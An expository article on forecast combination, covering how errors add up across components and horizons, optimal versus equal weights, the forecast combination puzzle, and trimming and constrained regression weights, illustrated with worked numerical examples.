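# Combining Forecasts Across Components and Horizons, and Why No Single Method Dominates

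## What can be combined, and how errors add up

Forecasters often need to turn several forecasts into one number. A central bank can forecast national inflation from forecasts for food, energy and rents. A manufacturer waiting on a delivery can add up the sales it expects in each week until the delivery arrives. In the 1980s the *Financial Times* regularly printed simple averages of economists' predictions, as Clemen noted in *Combining forecasts* (1989). People call all of these "combining", and the same few lines of algebra describe how the errors add up in each.

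Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea of averaging forecasts to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses of an ox's weight was remarkably close to the truth. In 1963 Barnard averaged two statistical forecasts of world airline passenger miles and got a smaller error variance than either forecast had alone. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting*, treats this result as the forerunner of the modern theory of combining forecasts. Clemen credits Reid, in 1968 and 1969, and Bates and Granger, in 1969, with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally.

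### Three operations with one name

In the narrow sense, "forecast combination" means taking a weighted average of rival forecasts of one quantity. If one economist forecasts 2% inflation for next year and another forecasts 3%, the simple average is 2.5%. Because both forecasts have the same target, any weights that sum to one give another inflation forecast, and a forecaster who distrusts one of the economists can drop that economist's forecast.

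An aggregate, such as a consumer price index, is a total or weighted average of several series, called its components. Adding up component forecasts differs from combining forecasts of the same series, because each component forecast has its own target and the weights come from the definition of the aggregate. If food makes up 15% of the index, the food forecast gets a weight of 0.15, however inaccurate it is.

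A forecast's horizon is how many periods ahead it is made. A cumulative quantity is the sum or average of one series over several future periods, such as demand during a four-week delivery time. One way to forecast it is to add the forecasts at horizons of one, two, three and four weeks. The forecaster again has to include every part, even week four, which is the hardest to predict.

Real problems involve combining forecasts across models, components and horizons at once. A retailer with two forecasting models, five products and a four-week delivery time has 40 weekly forecasts that all contribute to one total.

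The literature mostly treats combining rival forecasts of a single series as separate from reconciliation, which adjusts individually made forecasts of parts and totals so that the parts sum to the totals. Wang and colleagues review only the former, though they count reconciliation as a type of forecast combination too. *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2024) explains that classical combination handles one variable at a time and ignores the accounting identities that tie it to other variables, while reconciliation enforces those identities but usually starts from a single forecast per variable. The paper then derives both as special cases of one minimum-variance problem, so much of the separation is a matter of convention.

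### Models and measures of error

Most of these forecasts come from a few time-series models. An autoregression predicts a series as a constant plus a weighted sum of its own recent values. ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) adds recent forecast errors as predictors and, where the series drifts, models its changes instead of its levels. Exponential smoothing forecasts with a weighted average of past observations, in which the weights shrink exponentially as the observations get older.

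The simplest version of exponential smoothing moves the last forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome. With a fraction of 0.3, a forecast of 100 and an outcome of 110, the next forecast is 103. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, point out that this version is equivalent to one particular ARIMA model. The exponential smoothing and ARIMA families therefore overlap, so rival forecasts of a series can come from closely related methods, which tend to make similar errors.

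To compare forecasts, write the error as the outcome minus the forecast, e = y − f, so that a positive error means the forecast was too low. The bias is the average error. The error variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that average. Mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of the squared errors themselves, and it splits exactly:

MSE = bias² + error variance

A forecast that is too high by 1 on average, with an error variance of 4, has an MSE of 1² + 4 = 5. For an unbiased forecast, the MSE equals the error variance.

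MSE depends on the units of the series, which makes it awkward for comparing accuracy on, say, beer sales and electricity load. Percentage errors avoid the problem but break down when the outcome is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, objected that the measures in common use could give "infinite or undefined values" in ordinary situations, and proposed scaling the errors instead. Their mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, is

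MASE = (mean absolute error of the forecasts) / (mean absolute error of a naive forecast on past data)

where the naive forecast usually just repeats the last observation. If the series has moved by 5 units a period on average in the past, and the forecasts miss by 4 units on average, the MASE is 0.8. A value above 1 at a long horizon is no proof that the naive forecast would have done better, since the denominator normally comes from one-step errors and the naive forecast also gets worse with distance. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, supports the measure on the further ground that it fits the standard statistical tests of equal accuracy, which several of its competitors do not. The mean absolute percentage error nonetheless remains very popular in practice, according to *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025).

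### The best weight for two forecasts

Bates and Granger's question was how to weight two forecasts, f₁ and f₂, of the same outcome y. Assume that both are unbiased. Their errors have variances s₁² and s₂² and covariance c, which equals ρs₁s₂ when the errors have correlation ρ. The combined forecast is

f = w f₁ + (1 − w) f₂

Because the weights sum to one, y is also w y + (1 − w) y. Subtracting f from it shows that the combined error is the same weighted average of the two errors, w e₁ + (1 − w) e₂. Its mean is zero, so the combination is unbiased too. Its variance is

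V(w) = w² s₁² + (1 − w)² s₂² + 2w(1 − w) c

Setting the derivative with respect to w equal to zero gives

w s₁² − (1 − w) s₂² + (1 − 2w) c = 0

and collecting the terms in w gives the optimal weight on the first forecast:

w* = (s₂² − c) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c)

The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* add the check that this is a minimum. The second derivative of V is twice s₁² + s₂² − 2c, which is the variance of the difference between the two errors, and a variance is positive unless that difference never changes. Substituting w* back into V gives the smallest attainable error variance:

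V* = (s₁² s₂² − c²) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2c)

If two forecasts have error variances of 4 and 6.25 and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the standard deviations are 2 and 2.5, and the covariance is 0.4 × 2 × 2.5 = 2. The optimal weight on the better forecast is (6.25 − 2)/(4 + 6.25 − 4) = 4.25/6.25 = 0.68, which leaves 0.32 for the worse one. The error variance of the combination is (25 − 4)/6.25 = 3.36, compared with 3.56 for equal weights and 4 for the better forecast alone. Adding a clearly inferior forecast therefore cuts the MSE by 16%, but the standard deviation falls by only about 8%, from 2 to about 1.83.

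V* can never exceed the smaller of the two variances, because weights of one and zero were always available. How far below it falls depends on the relative size of the error variances and on the correlation between the errors, two of the factors that Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, singles out. With variances of 4 and 6.25 throughout, the formula gives:

| Error correlation | Optimal weight on the better forecast | Error variance, optimal weights | Error variance, equal weights |
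|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.58 | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 2.44 | 2.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 3.36 | 3.56 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.56 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 3.80 | 4.81 |

At a correlation of 0.8, which equals s₁/s₂, the worse forecast is of no use. Above 0.8 its optimal weight is negative, because when two forecasts err in the same direction and one errs by more, subtracting some of the worse forecast cancels part of the shared error. Equal weights do worse than the better forecast alone when the correlation is above about 0.58.

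If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the optimal weight on each is one half, whatever the correlation ρ between their errors. The combined forecast then has error variance s²(1 + ρ)/2, where s² is the error variance of each forecast alone, so combining reduces the variance whenever ρ is less than one.

Small mistakes in the weight cost little. The variance above the minimum works out as

V(w) − V* = (w − w*)² (s₁² + s₂² − 2c)

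so in the worked case a weight that misses by 0.1 adds only 0.06 to an error variance of 3.36. Equal weights miss by 0.18 and add 0.20. The flatness of this curve has a part in the forecast combination puzzle, the repeated finding that equal weights do as well as or better than estimated ones.

All of this assumes unbiased forecasts, but combining can also help when forecasts are biased in opposite directions. One of Bates and Granger's examples combined two trend models of British output in gas, electricity and water. Clements reports a recalculation for 1950 to 1965, in which the sum of squared errors was 263.3 for the linear trend, 84.4 for the exponential trend, and 78.8 for a combination with a weight of 0.16 on the linear trend. Including the linear trend helped even though it was much less accurate on its own. Its forecasts were too low on average (mean error 2.1) and those from the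 exponential trend were too high (mean error −1.1), so averaging let the two biases offset each other.

Correcting the exponential forecasts for their past average error, using only information available at the time, reduced their sum of squared errors to 77.0 without any combining. With both forecasts corrected this way, the best weight on the linear trend was −0.22, which gave a sum of squared errors of 72.6. Both sets of combining weights came from the full record of errors, so no forecaster could have used them in 1950. On these figures, most of the gain in this early example of combination came from removing bias.

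### More than two forecasts

Newbold and Granger extended the result to any number of forecasts in 1974. Collect the error variances and covariances of N forecasts in an N × N matrix Σ, the weights in a vector w, and let ι be a vector of N ones. The forecaster minimises the combined error variance w′Σw subject to ι′w = 1. The first-order condition makes Σw proportional to ι, so w is proportional to Σ⁻¹ι, and scaling the weights to sum to one gives

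w* = Σ⁻¹ι / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι), with error variance V* = 1 / (ι′Σ⁻¹ι)

In the worked example, Σ has diagonal entries 4 and 6.25 and off-diagonal entries 2. The rows of its inverse sum to 4.25/21 and 2/21, so the weights are 0.68 and 0.32 and the variance is 21/6.25 = 3.36, as before.

In practice, Σ must be estimated from past errors, and the record may be short. Two forecasts require estimates of three variances and covariances, and ten forecasts require 55. One option is to ignore the covariances and weight each forecast in proportion to the inverse of its error variance. Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018) provide this option in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package* because the covariances are difficult to estimate precisely. In the worked case, it gives weights of 0.61 and 0.39 and an error variance of 3.39, which is very close to the optimum.

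A simple average requires no estimates at all. Whoever uses one is treating the forecasts as exchangeable, as Clemen and Winkler (1986) put it, meaning that nothing known about them favours one over another. If every forecast has the same error variance s² and every pair has the same correlation ρ, equal weights are in fact optimal, and the variance is

V = s² [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

Averaging forecasts reduces the part of the error that is specific to each forecast and leaves the part they share. If each forecast's error has a variance of 4 and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average of two forecasts has an error variance of 3 and the average of ten has 2.2. Adding more forecasts never brings it below 2.

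Granger showed in 1989, in an argument that Clements sets out, that even the best weights on a given set of forecasts can leave some of the forecasters' information unused. In a simplified version, the outcome is y = x + u₁ + u₂. Both forecasters observe x, and each also observes one of two independent signals, u₁ and u₂, with mean zero and variance 1. The first forecasts x + u₁ and the second x + u₂. Each forecast has an error variance of 1, and their average, which is the optimal combination of the two, has an error variance of 0.5. A third forecast, x, uses only public information and has an error variance of 2, the worst of the three. Yet adding the two private forecasts and subtracting the public one gives y exactly. The average gives each private signal only half weight, while subtracting the public forecast lets both signals count in full without counting x twice.

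### Errors of a sum

When the forecasts are of different components or different periods, the forecaster no longer chooses the weights, but the variance follows the same rule. For a plain sum of forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ, the error variance of the total is

Var(e₁ + … + eₙ) = (sum of the n variances) + 2 × (sum of the covariances over all pairs)

For an index with fixed weights a, it is a′Σa, the same expression as for a combination with a in place of w.

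Consider two components, each with an error variance of 4. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the covariance is 2 and the error variance of the total is 4 + 4 + 2 × 2 = 12. If the correlation is −0.5, the error variance of the total is 4 + 4 − 2 × 2 = 4, the same as for one component. Errors can be positively correlated when an unexpectedly mild winter lowers sales of both gas and heating oil. They can be negatively correlated when shoppers switch between two brands, which pushes one forecast error up and the other down. The accuracy of the individual component forecasts is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the total.

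When forecasts for successive periods are added, the usual concern is that their errors are positively correlated. If four monthly forecasts have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 (a variance of 100), the error of the four-month total has a variance of 400 and a standard deviation of 20. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, each of the six pairs adds 2 × 50 = 100 to the variance, which rises to 1,000, and the standard deviation rises to 31.6. A planner who assumed independence would understate the standard deviation by more than a third and run out of stock more often than intended.

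Errors at neighbouring horizons are correlated because they share some of the same shocks. In an autoregression where each value equals φ times the previous one plus a new shock, the one-month error is the first shock, ε₁. The two-month error is ε₂ + φε₁, since part of the first shock carries over. With φ = 0.8 and shocks of variance 1, the two errors have variances of 1 and 1.64 and a correlation of about 0.62. Their sum has a variance of 4.24, but adding the two variances and ignoring the covariance would give 2.64.

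Simulation accounts for these correlations without algebra. OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates* fits an exponential smoothing model to Australian monthly gas production, simulates 10,000 possible paths for the next six months, and adds up each path. The average total was 281.7, almost the same as the 281.8 from adding the six monthly forecasts. The simulated totals also gave a 95% interval from 254 to 311, which could not have been calculated from the six monthly intervals alone.

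Bias accumulates faster than independent noise. If each of the four monthly forecasts is also too low by 5 on average, the total is too low by 20 on average. In the independent case, the squared bias and the variance then each contribute 400 to the MSE. Over 16 months, the bias would be 80 and the standard deviation 40. A bias too small to notice in monthly errors can therefore dominate the error of a yearly total. The bias of an average of rival forecasts, however, is only the weighted average of their biases.

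Whether forecasts can be added up also depends on the error measure. The forecast that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, and the mean of a total is the sum of the means, whatever the correlations. The forecast that minimises expected absolute error, and with it the MASE, is the median. The sum of the medians is generally not the median of the total when the distributions are lopsided, as they often are for daily sales of a single product.

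The commentary *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) considers two independent series, each with a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.68. The best forecast of the total under squared error is 4, the sum of the two means. The best forecast under absolute error is the median of the total, about 3.67, but the two medians sum to only 3.36. The median of the total drops to 3.42 if the series have a strong positive correlation and rises to 3.83 if the correlation is negative. In a case like this, a forecaster who tunes each component for the lowest MASE and then adds the results will forecast the total too low.

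## The case for equal weights

Many forecasters hold that forecasts of the same quantity should get equal weights unless there is a strong reason not to. Bates and Granger's optimal weights depend on error variances and covariances that nobody knows in practice. Much of the forecasting industry already averages forecasts. For example, Consensus Economics, which collects and sells economists' forecasts, appears to report simple means, according to Elliott and Liao (2025) in *Combining Forecasts – On Why Averaging Beats Optimal Linear Weights*.

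### The record

In a 1989 review listing more than 200 works, Clemen concluded that combining forecasts improves accuracy substantially and that simple methods often work reasonably well relative to complex ones. He catalogued the studies and left the critical assessment to others. One of the large studies in the review is the M-competition, which Makridakis and colleagues reported in 1982. Researchers applied many methods to 1,001 economic series and forecast values that the methods had not seen. The organisers also tried two ways of combining the forecasts, and both did well against the individual methods, with the simple average doing better than the other. Newbold and Granger found in 1974 that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and Winkler and Makridakis confirmed this in 1983.

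Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* (2001) collected 30 comparisons between equally weighted averages and the forecasts that went into them. Averaging reduced the error by 3% to 24%, with a mean of 12.5%. These reductions are relative to the typical error of the individual forecasts, so they measure the gain over picking one forecast at random. They don't show whether estimated weights would have done better.

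Stock and Watson (2004) used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country, in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. Each predictor produced its own forecast of output growth. On average these forecasts were worse than a simple autoregression, and a predictor that worked in one country or decade often failed in another. But combinations of the forecasts often beat the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, responded least to each forecast's recent performance. Stock and Watson named the forecast combination puzzle in this study, as Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) recount in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*.

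Genre and co-authors (2013) took individual forecasts of euro-area growth, inflation and unemployment from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, combined them by several methods, and compared the results with the simple average. Qian and colleagues report that some of the complicated methods looked promising, but that the improvement became unclear once the evaluation included the financial crisis. No method reliably beat equal weights, which is a weaker finding than equal weights beating the other methods.

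An average doesn't need many forecasts to work. In *Averages of Forecasts*, Makridakis and Winkler (1983) found that as they averaged more methods, accuracy improved and the choice of methods mattered less. The gains shrank quickly as they added methods, and *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) finds the same pattern among economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Clemen cites a 1978 study by Libby and Blashfield in which the first two or three forecasts delivered most of the improvement.

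Qian and colleagues give two reasons to discount this record somewhat. Researchers usually screen out poor forecasts before combining the rest, which makes equal weights look safer than they would be on an unscreened set. They also suspect publication bias, since people tend not to emphasise the simple average when it does badly.

### The cost of estimating a weight

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to the error in estimating weights from a limited number of past forecasts. With two unbiased forecasts, missing the best weight costs the squared miss times Var(e₁ − e₂), as before. For equal weights the miss is fixed. For an estimated weight ŵ, it depends on which past errors the forecaster happened to observe. If ŵ is right on average, its expected squared miss is simply its sampling variance, so

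expected cost of estimation = Var(ŵ) × Var(e₁ − e₂)

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, derive this term for weights that are independent of the new forecasts.

To find Var(ŵ), write the combined error as e₂ − w(e₂ − e₁). Choosing the w that makes the squares of this as small as possible over past data amounts to regressing e₂ on the difference e₂ − e₁, with w as the slope. The sampling variance of a regression slope is roughly the residual variance divided by the number of observations, T, times the variance of the regressor. The residual here is the error of the best combination, which has variance V*. Hence

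Var(ŵ) ≈ V* / [T × Var(e₁ − e₂)], and the expected cost of estimation ≈ V* / T

In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.4, V* is 3.36 and Var(e₁ − e₂) is 6.25. The estimated weight therefore has a sampling variance of about 0.54/T, which adds about 3.36/T to the expected error variance. Equal weights add 0.20, so the estimated weight is expected to do worse when there are fewer than about 17 past errors. With 10 past errors, its expected error variance is about 3.70, compared with 3.56 for equal weights. With 40, it is about 3.44.

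The approximation slightly favors estimation in samples this small. If the errors are normal, the exact divisor is T − 2, and the estimated weight needs 19 past errors to outperform equal weights.

The calculation also assumes that the variances and covariance are constant over time and that errors in different periods are independent. Overlapping forecasts break the second assumption. Two forecasts of growth over the next year, made one quarter apart, have three of their four quarters in common, so their errors are strongly related, and 17 such errors hold much less information than 17 independent ones.

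Seventeen is a low bar, but only because one forecast in the example is clearly better than the other. Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even sample for any pair:

T = 4 s₁² s₂² (1 − ρ²) / (s₂² − s₁²)²

The gap between the variances is squared in the denominator, so the required sample grows very fast as the forecasts become similar in accuracy. With a standard deviation of 2 for the better forecast, the formula gives:

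| Standard deviation of the worse forecast | Break-even T, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 420 | 353 | 151 |
| 2.25 | 72 | 60 | 26 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 17 | 7 |

When the standard deviations of two forecasts' errors differ by 5% and the correlation between the errors is 0.4, a forecaster needs 353 past errors, or 88 years of quarterly data, before estimating the weight gives a more accurate combined forecast than equal weights.

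Combining more forecasts means estimating more weights. For m forecasts and T periods of data, Elliott and Liao put the expected loss from estimating the weights at (m − 1)/T of the smallest attainable error variance, in the best case for the regression. With 40 quarters of data, the loss is 5% for three forecasts and 22.5% for ten. Data are less scarce when one set of weights can serve many series, as in stacking, which trains a second model to combine the forecasts.

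Claeskens and colleagues checked the argument by simulation. In each of a million runs per setting, they generated 30 observations from an autoregression with two lags and combined a forecast that used only the first lag with one that used only the second. In one setting the two forecasts were equally accurate, so equal weights were optimal. The error variance was 1.032 with equal weights and 1.067 with the estimated optimal weight, an increase of 3.5%, which is close to the 1/T that the approximation predicts. In another setting one forecast was much better than the other, and the estimated weight reduced the error variance from 2.71 to 2.28.

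Inverse-variance weights, which ignore the covariance, gave 1.034 in the first setting and 2.32 in the second. The forecaster lost very little when equal weights were right and kept most of the gain when they were wrong. Smith and Wallis also recommend ignoring the covariance to anyone who still wants to estimate weights, and this fits what Newbold and Granger found in 1974.

Estimated weights can also bias a combination of unbiased forecasts. Claeskens and colleagues show that this can happen when the weights are correlated with the forecasts, as they may be if the forecaster estimates both from the same data. In their simulations this bias was negligible, and nearly all the loss of accuracy came from the variance of the weights.

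Estimation error is the best-supported explanation of the puzzle, but it explains why equal weights do better only if they are already close to optimal. Smith and Wallis's formal result covers the case where the best weight is exactly one half. Whether real forecasts come close to that case has to be tested on data.

### How much there is to gain

Elliott and Liao ask how much a forecaster could gain from knowing the optimal weights exactly. They split each forecast error into a shock that nobody could foresee and the forecaster's own noise. Weights can reduce only the noise, so the possible percentage gain is small for anything hard to predict.

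They then estimated the noise in forecasts of US real GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, from late 1968 to 2019. For each pair of forecasters with at least 40 periods in common, they compared the two variances and calculated the correlation. The variances were mostly similar, and the correlations were all positive and usually strong. The simple average beat estimated weights out of sample in about half of the 6,648 groups of three forecasters.

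*Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* (Elliott, 2011) presented an earlier version of the argument, using shorter records. It covered 9,015 groups of three with at least 15 quarters in common, estimated the weights on the first two-thirds of each record and tested them on the rest. The average beat the estimated weights in more than half of the groups.

Elliott and Liao drew random correlation matrices in which all forecasters are equally accurate, no correlation is negative and no optimal weight is negative. The gain from using the optimal weights instead of equal weights was below 5% in the vast majority of draws. With seven forecasts and 100 past periods, nearly all of the gains were smaller than the expected increase in error from estimating the weights, and with 200 periods 90% of them were. In a simulation with seven forecasts and 100 periods, the average MSE was 1.404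 with the true optimal weights, 1.427 with equal weights and 1.495 with estimated weights.

The ban on negative weights matters a great deal. When Elliott and Liao dropped it and kept everything else the same, the MSE was 1.313 with the true optimal weights, 1.398 with estimated weights and 1.469 with equal weights, so estimated weights did better than equal ones. The survey data show similar accuracy and positive correlation, but the sign restriction is an assumption. In the 2011 version, Elliott justified it partly by the good record of simple averages, which makes it an awkward premise for explaining that record. Negative weights arise when errors are strongly correlated, as the two-forecast example showed at a correlation of 0.9. The small-gains argument is convincing for forecasters who are nearly interchangeable, but less so for a mixed set of models.

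### Differences too small to detect

Part of the puzzle may lie in how researchers compare forecasts. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) examines the standard test of whether one combination is more accurate than another. Forecasters usually estimate each model's parameters first and the weights afterwards. Sampling variation in the underlying models can then be much larger than the effect of the weights, so the test rarely finds a difference.

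In one of their experiments, where the best weight was 0.25, the test comparing the estimated combination with equal weights found equal weights inferior less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. They also show that the smallest gap between weights that the test can detect shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size rather than the usual square root, so halving that gap takes 16 times as much data instead of four times.

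Even when the best weight doesn't have to be estimated, its advantage over equal weights is hard to detect. Suppose a forecaster in the earlier example knew that the best weight was 0.68, and the errors were normal and independent over time. The forecaster would still need about 185 outcomes, or 46 years of quarterly data, to have an even chance of detecting the advantage with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

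This explains why studies so often find that equal weights do as well as estimated ones. It doesn't explain why equal weights do better, which requires estimation error or some other cause. Smith and Wallis made a related point about an earlier study by Stock and Watson, judging that the simple average's advantage there had "no practical significance".

Frazier and colleagues recommend estimating the models and the weights together, and report that this removed the puzzle in forecasts of daily S&P 500 returns. This requires access to the models. A forecaster who has only published forecasts or survey responses can estimate only the weights.

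### Insurance against sudden shifts

The calculations so far assume a stable world, and Stock and Watson found their results hard to explain under that assumption. The relative accuracy of their forecasts kept changing, yet the combinations that ignored recent performance did best. In *Pooling of Forecasts*, Hendry and Clements (2002) offer an explanation based on deterministic shifts, which are sudden changes in, for example, the average level of a series. They show that when such shifts occur and every model is wrong in a different way, a combination can beat the best individual forecast, and a plain average may beat estimated weights.

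A shift can make one model much less accurate and barely affect another. A model that always pulls its forecasts back towards a long-run average will keep missing in the same direction after that average moves, while one that starts from the latest observation soon recovers. Weights estimated before the shift reflect which models were accurate in the old conditions.

In the earlier example with a best weight of 0.68, suppose that a shift gives one of the two forecasts a bias of 4. If that forecast has the larger weight, the combination has a bias of 0.68 × 4 = 2.72 and an MSE of 3.36 + 2.72² = 10.76. If it has the smaller weight, the bias is 1.28 and the MSE is 5.00. With equal weights, the bias is 2 in either case and the MSE is 3.56 + 4 = 7.56. If both cases are equally likely, the expected MSE with the supposedly optimal weights is 7.88, so equal weights are better on average as well as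 less risky. In this example, equal weights have the lower expected MSE after any shift that causes a bias of more than 2.5.

In calm periods, equal weights raise error variance by 0.20, so the protection they offer is only worthwhile if shifts are large or frequent enough. That protection also depends on the models failing differently. If an unexpected recession biases every forecast by 4, the average is biased by 4 too. And if the forecaster can tell in advance which model is more vulnerable, equal weights make no use of that knowledge.

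Estimation error and shifts reinforce each other, because the usual response to shifts is to estimate weights from recent data only, which reduces T and makes the weights noisier. Cutting the sample from 60 quarters of errors to the latest 15 quadruples the expected loss from estimation error.

### Where equal weights fail

Qian and colleagues dispute that the simple average is robust. They argue that, without screening, its performance can change substantially when someone adds a poor or redundant forecast.

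In one of their examples, the outcome is a predictable part plus noise. The first forecast comes from the correct model, and the second is the historical mean. With enough data, the first forecast's only error is the noise. The equal-weight average of the two also misses half of the predictable part, which adds a quarter of that part's variance to the MSE. If the predictable part and the noise have the same variance, the average's MSE is 25% higher than the first forecast's. Combining can't help here because the second forecast contains no information that the first lacks.

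A single very bad forecast can do more damage. Suppose four forecasts each have an error variance of 4, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors. Their average has an error variance of 2.5. Adding a fifth forecast with an error variance of 100, uncorrelated with the others, raises the average's error variance to 5.6, which is worse than any of the original four.

Averaging also can't help much when the methods being averaged all share the same weakness. That may be why TimesFM-3, a large neural network pretrained on many series, beat a plain average of three classical methods.

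Near-duplicate methods cause a less obvious problem. If two methods have independent errors, each with a variance of 4, their average has an error variance of 2. But if the average includes four minor variants of the first method and one version of the second, the first method effectively gets a weight of 0.8, and the error variance rises to about 2.72. This happens easily when software produces a dozen versions of exponential smoothing and only one model of another kind.

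Elliott and Liao prove that near-duplicate forecasts hurt the simple average most when forecasters are equally accurate and no correlations or optimal weights are negative. The best combination in that case is a simple average of only the distinct forecasts. In their simulations with eight forecasts, six of them almost identical, and 100 past periods, the MSE was 1.735 for the simple average, 1.614 for estimated weights and 1.530 for a method that tries different subsets of the forecasts and averages the subset with the best past record. When only one of the eight forecasts was redundant, the simple average was best, with an MSE of 1.156, compared with 1.230 for estimated weights and 1.214 for the subset method.

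### Medians and trimming

The median and the trimmed mean protect against bad forecasts without estimating any weights. The median is the middle forecast by size, and a trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. If five economists forecast inflation of 2.0%, 2.1%, 2.3%, 2.4% and 6.0%, the mean is 2.96%. The median is 2.3% and the trimmed mean is about 2.27%, and both would be the same if the highest forecast were 60%.

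Elliott cites a study in which Stock and Watson compared 49 methods on many US macroeconomic series and found that the mean and the median of the forecasts worked best.

The median protects against bad forecasts, but it is less accurate than the mean when there are none. For five forecasts with independent normal errors, the median's error variance is about 43% higher. The difference is much smaller when the forecasts share a large part of their error, because neither method can remove that part. If each forecast has an error variance of 4 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance is 2.4 for the mean and about 2.57 for the median, a difference of 7%. A single extreme forecast also has little effect on the median, whether it contains a typing error or correctly predicts a crisis.

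"Trimming" can also mean dropping forecasters with poor past records, which Elliott and Liao describe as standard advice. This uses past errors only to decide which forecasters to keep, so it needs much less information from the data than estimating a full set of weights does. The remaining forecasters tend to be similar in accuracy, and equal weights sacrifice the least accuracy in that case.

Neither the median nor the trimmed mean solves the problem of duplicate forecasts. If four of five forecasts are nearly the same, the median will fall among those four, and the fifth will have almost no influence even if it is the only independent one. It is better to average the variants of each method first, then average across methods.

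## The case for estimated weights

Estimated weights can beat equal weights when there are enough past errors to estimate them well. With two forecasts whose errors have variances of 4 and 6.25 and a correlation of 0.4, an estimated weight does as well as equal weights once there are about 17 past errors. A central bank with ten forecasts and 40 quarters of data has too few errors to estimate its weights well. But a retailer with thousands of products gets thousands of new forecast errors every day, and can use one set of weights for all the products. Advocates of estimated weights argue that a forecaster with that much data has no reason to give a good model and a poor one the same weight.

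### Weights from each forecast's own record

The simplest learned weights depend only on how accurate each forecast has been. Forecast i gets

w_i = MSE_i^(−k) / (sum of MSE_j^(−k) over all forecasts j)

With k = 1, these are Bates and Granger's inverse-error weights. Setting k = 0 gives equal weights, and a very large k gives almost all the weight to the forecast with the best record. In the example, setting k to ½, 1 and 2 gives the better forecast weights of 0.56, 0.61 and 0.71, and the optimal weight is 0.68. The combined error variances are 3.46, 3.39 and 3.37, compared with 3.56 for equal weights, so the exact choice of k matters little here.

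Inverse-error weights are never negative. But they ignore correlation, so they don't solve the problem of near-duplicate methods. If all the forecasts in a pool are equally accurate, these weights are the same as equal weights.

### Weights from a regression

In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan pointed out that a forecaster can find weights by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts:

y = a + w₁f₁ + … + w_m f_m + error

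The combining regression has three versions. One drops the intercept a and leaves the weights free, another makes the weights sum to one, and the last keeps the intercept and leaves the weights free. The intercept corrects for a bias that the forecasts share. A weighted average can't do this, because if every forecast is too low, their average is too low as well.

The case for making the weights sum to one comes from writing out the combined error. Without an intercept, it is

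y − Σw_i f_i = (1 − Σw_i) y + Σw_i e_i

If the weights sum to 0.9, the forecast error includes a tenth of the outcome. The forecast is then 0.2 points too low when inflation is 2% and 0.8 points too low when it is 8%. Because inflation moves slowly, these errors are similar from quarter to quarter, as Diebold noted in 1988, and so they are partly predictable.

Sometimes, though, the best weights don't sum to one. If Granger's two forecasters each have one private signal and no public information, averaging their forecasts leaves an error variance of 0.5, while adding them, with a weight of one on each, leaves no error.

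### What constraints buy

Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) compare the effects of these restrictions in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. Restrictions always worsen the fit to past data because they rule out weights that might have fitted better. They tend to add bias to new forecasts, but they limit how much the estimated weights vary from sample to sample. If the weights must lie between zero and one and sum to one, their squares sum to at most one. If they only have to lie between zero and one, their squares can sum to as much as the number of forecasts, and without either rule there is no limit. These results bound the possible error, so they don't determine which restriction will do best on a given dataset.

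For that, Zou and colleagues ran simulations with 10,000 observations. Each candidate model used only three or four of the available predictors, and the models' predictors either overlapped or did not. The table gives the mean squared error of regression weights on new data in four of the 16 settings:

| Predictors | Models | No constraint | Sum to one | Between zero and one | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
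| Normal, uncorrelated | Separate | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 6.18 |
| Normal, correlated | Overlapping | 1.29 | 2.59 | 1.30 | 2.26 |
| Heavy-tailed, uncorrelated | Overlapping | 483.1 | 397.0 | 22.6 | 28.7 |
| Heavy-tailed, correlated | Overlapping | 60.0 | 153.8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Requiring weights to be positive and sum to one fails badly in the top row because each model has a separate piece of the information, as in the two-signal example. The right combination adds the forecasts up, but these constraints only allow averaging. (Requiring only that the weights sum to one presumably avoids the problem by putting large negative weights on models that contribute little.) Rival inflation forecasts mostly share the same public information, so this row probably exaggerates how much accuracy the usual constraints lose.

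The heavy-tailed rows show that unconstrained weights are risky even when data are plentiful, because a few extreme observations can dominate a regression. In the third row, unconstrained weights had less than a quarter of the squared residuals of weights between zero and one on past data, but 21 times the error on new data.

Keeping each weight between zero and one, without restricting their sum, was the best regression method or within 2% of the best in 15 of the 16 settings. It also dropped many models. In the third row, 74% of the models got a weight of exactly zero.

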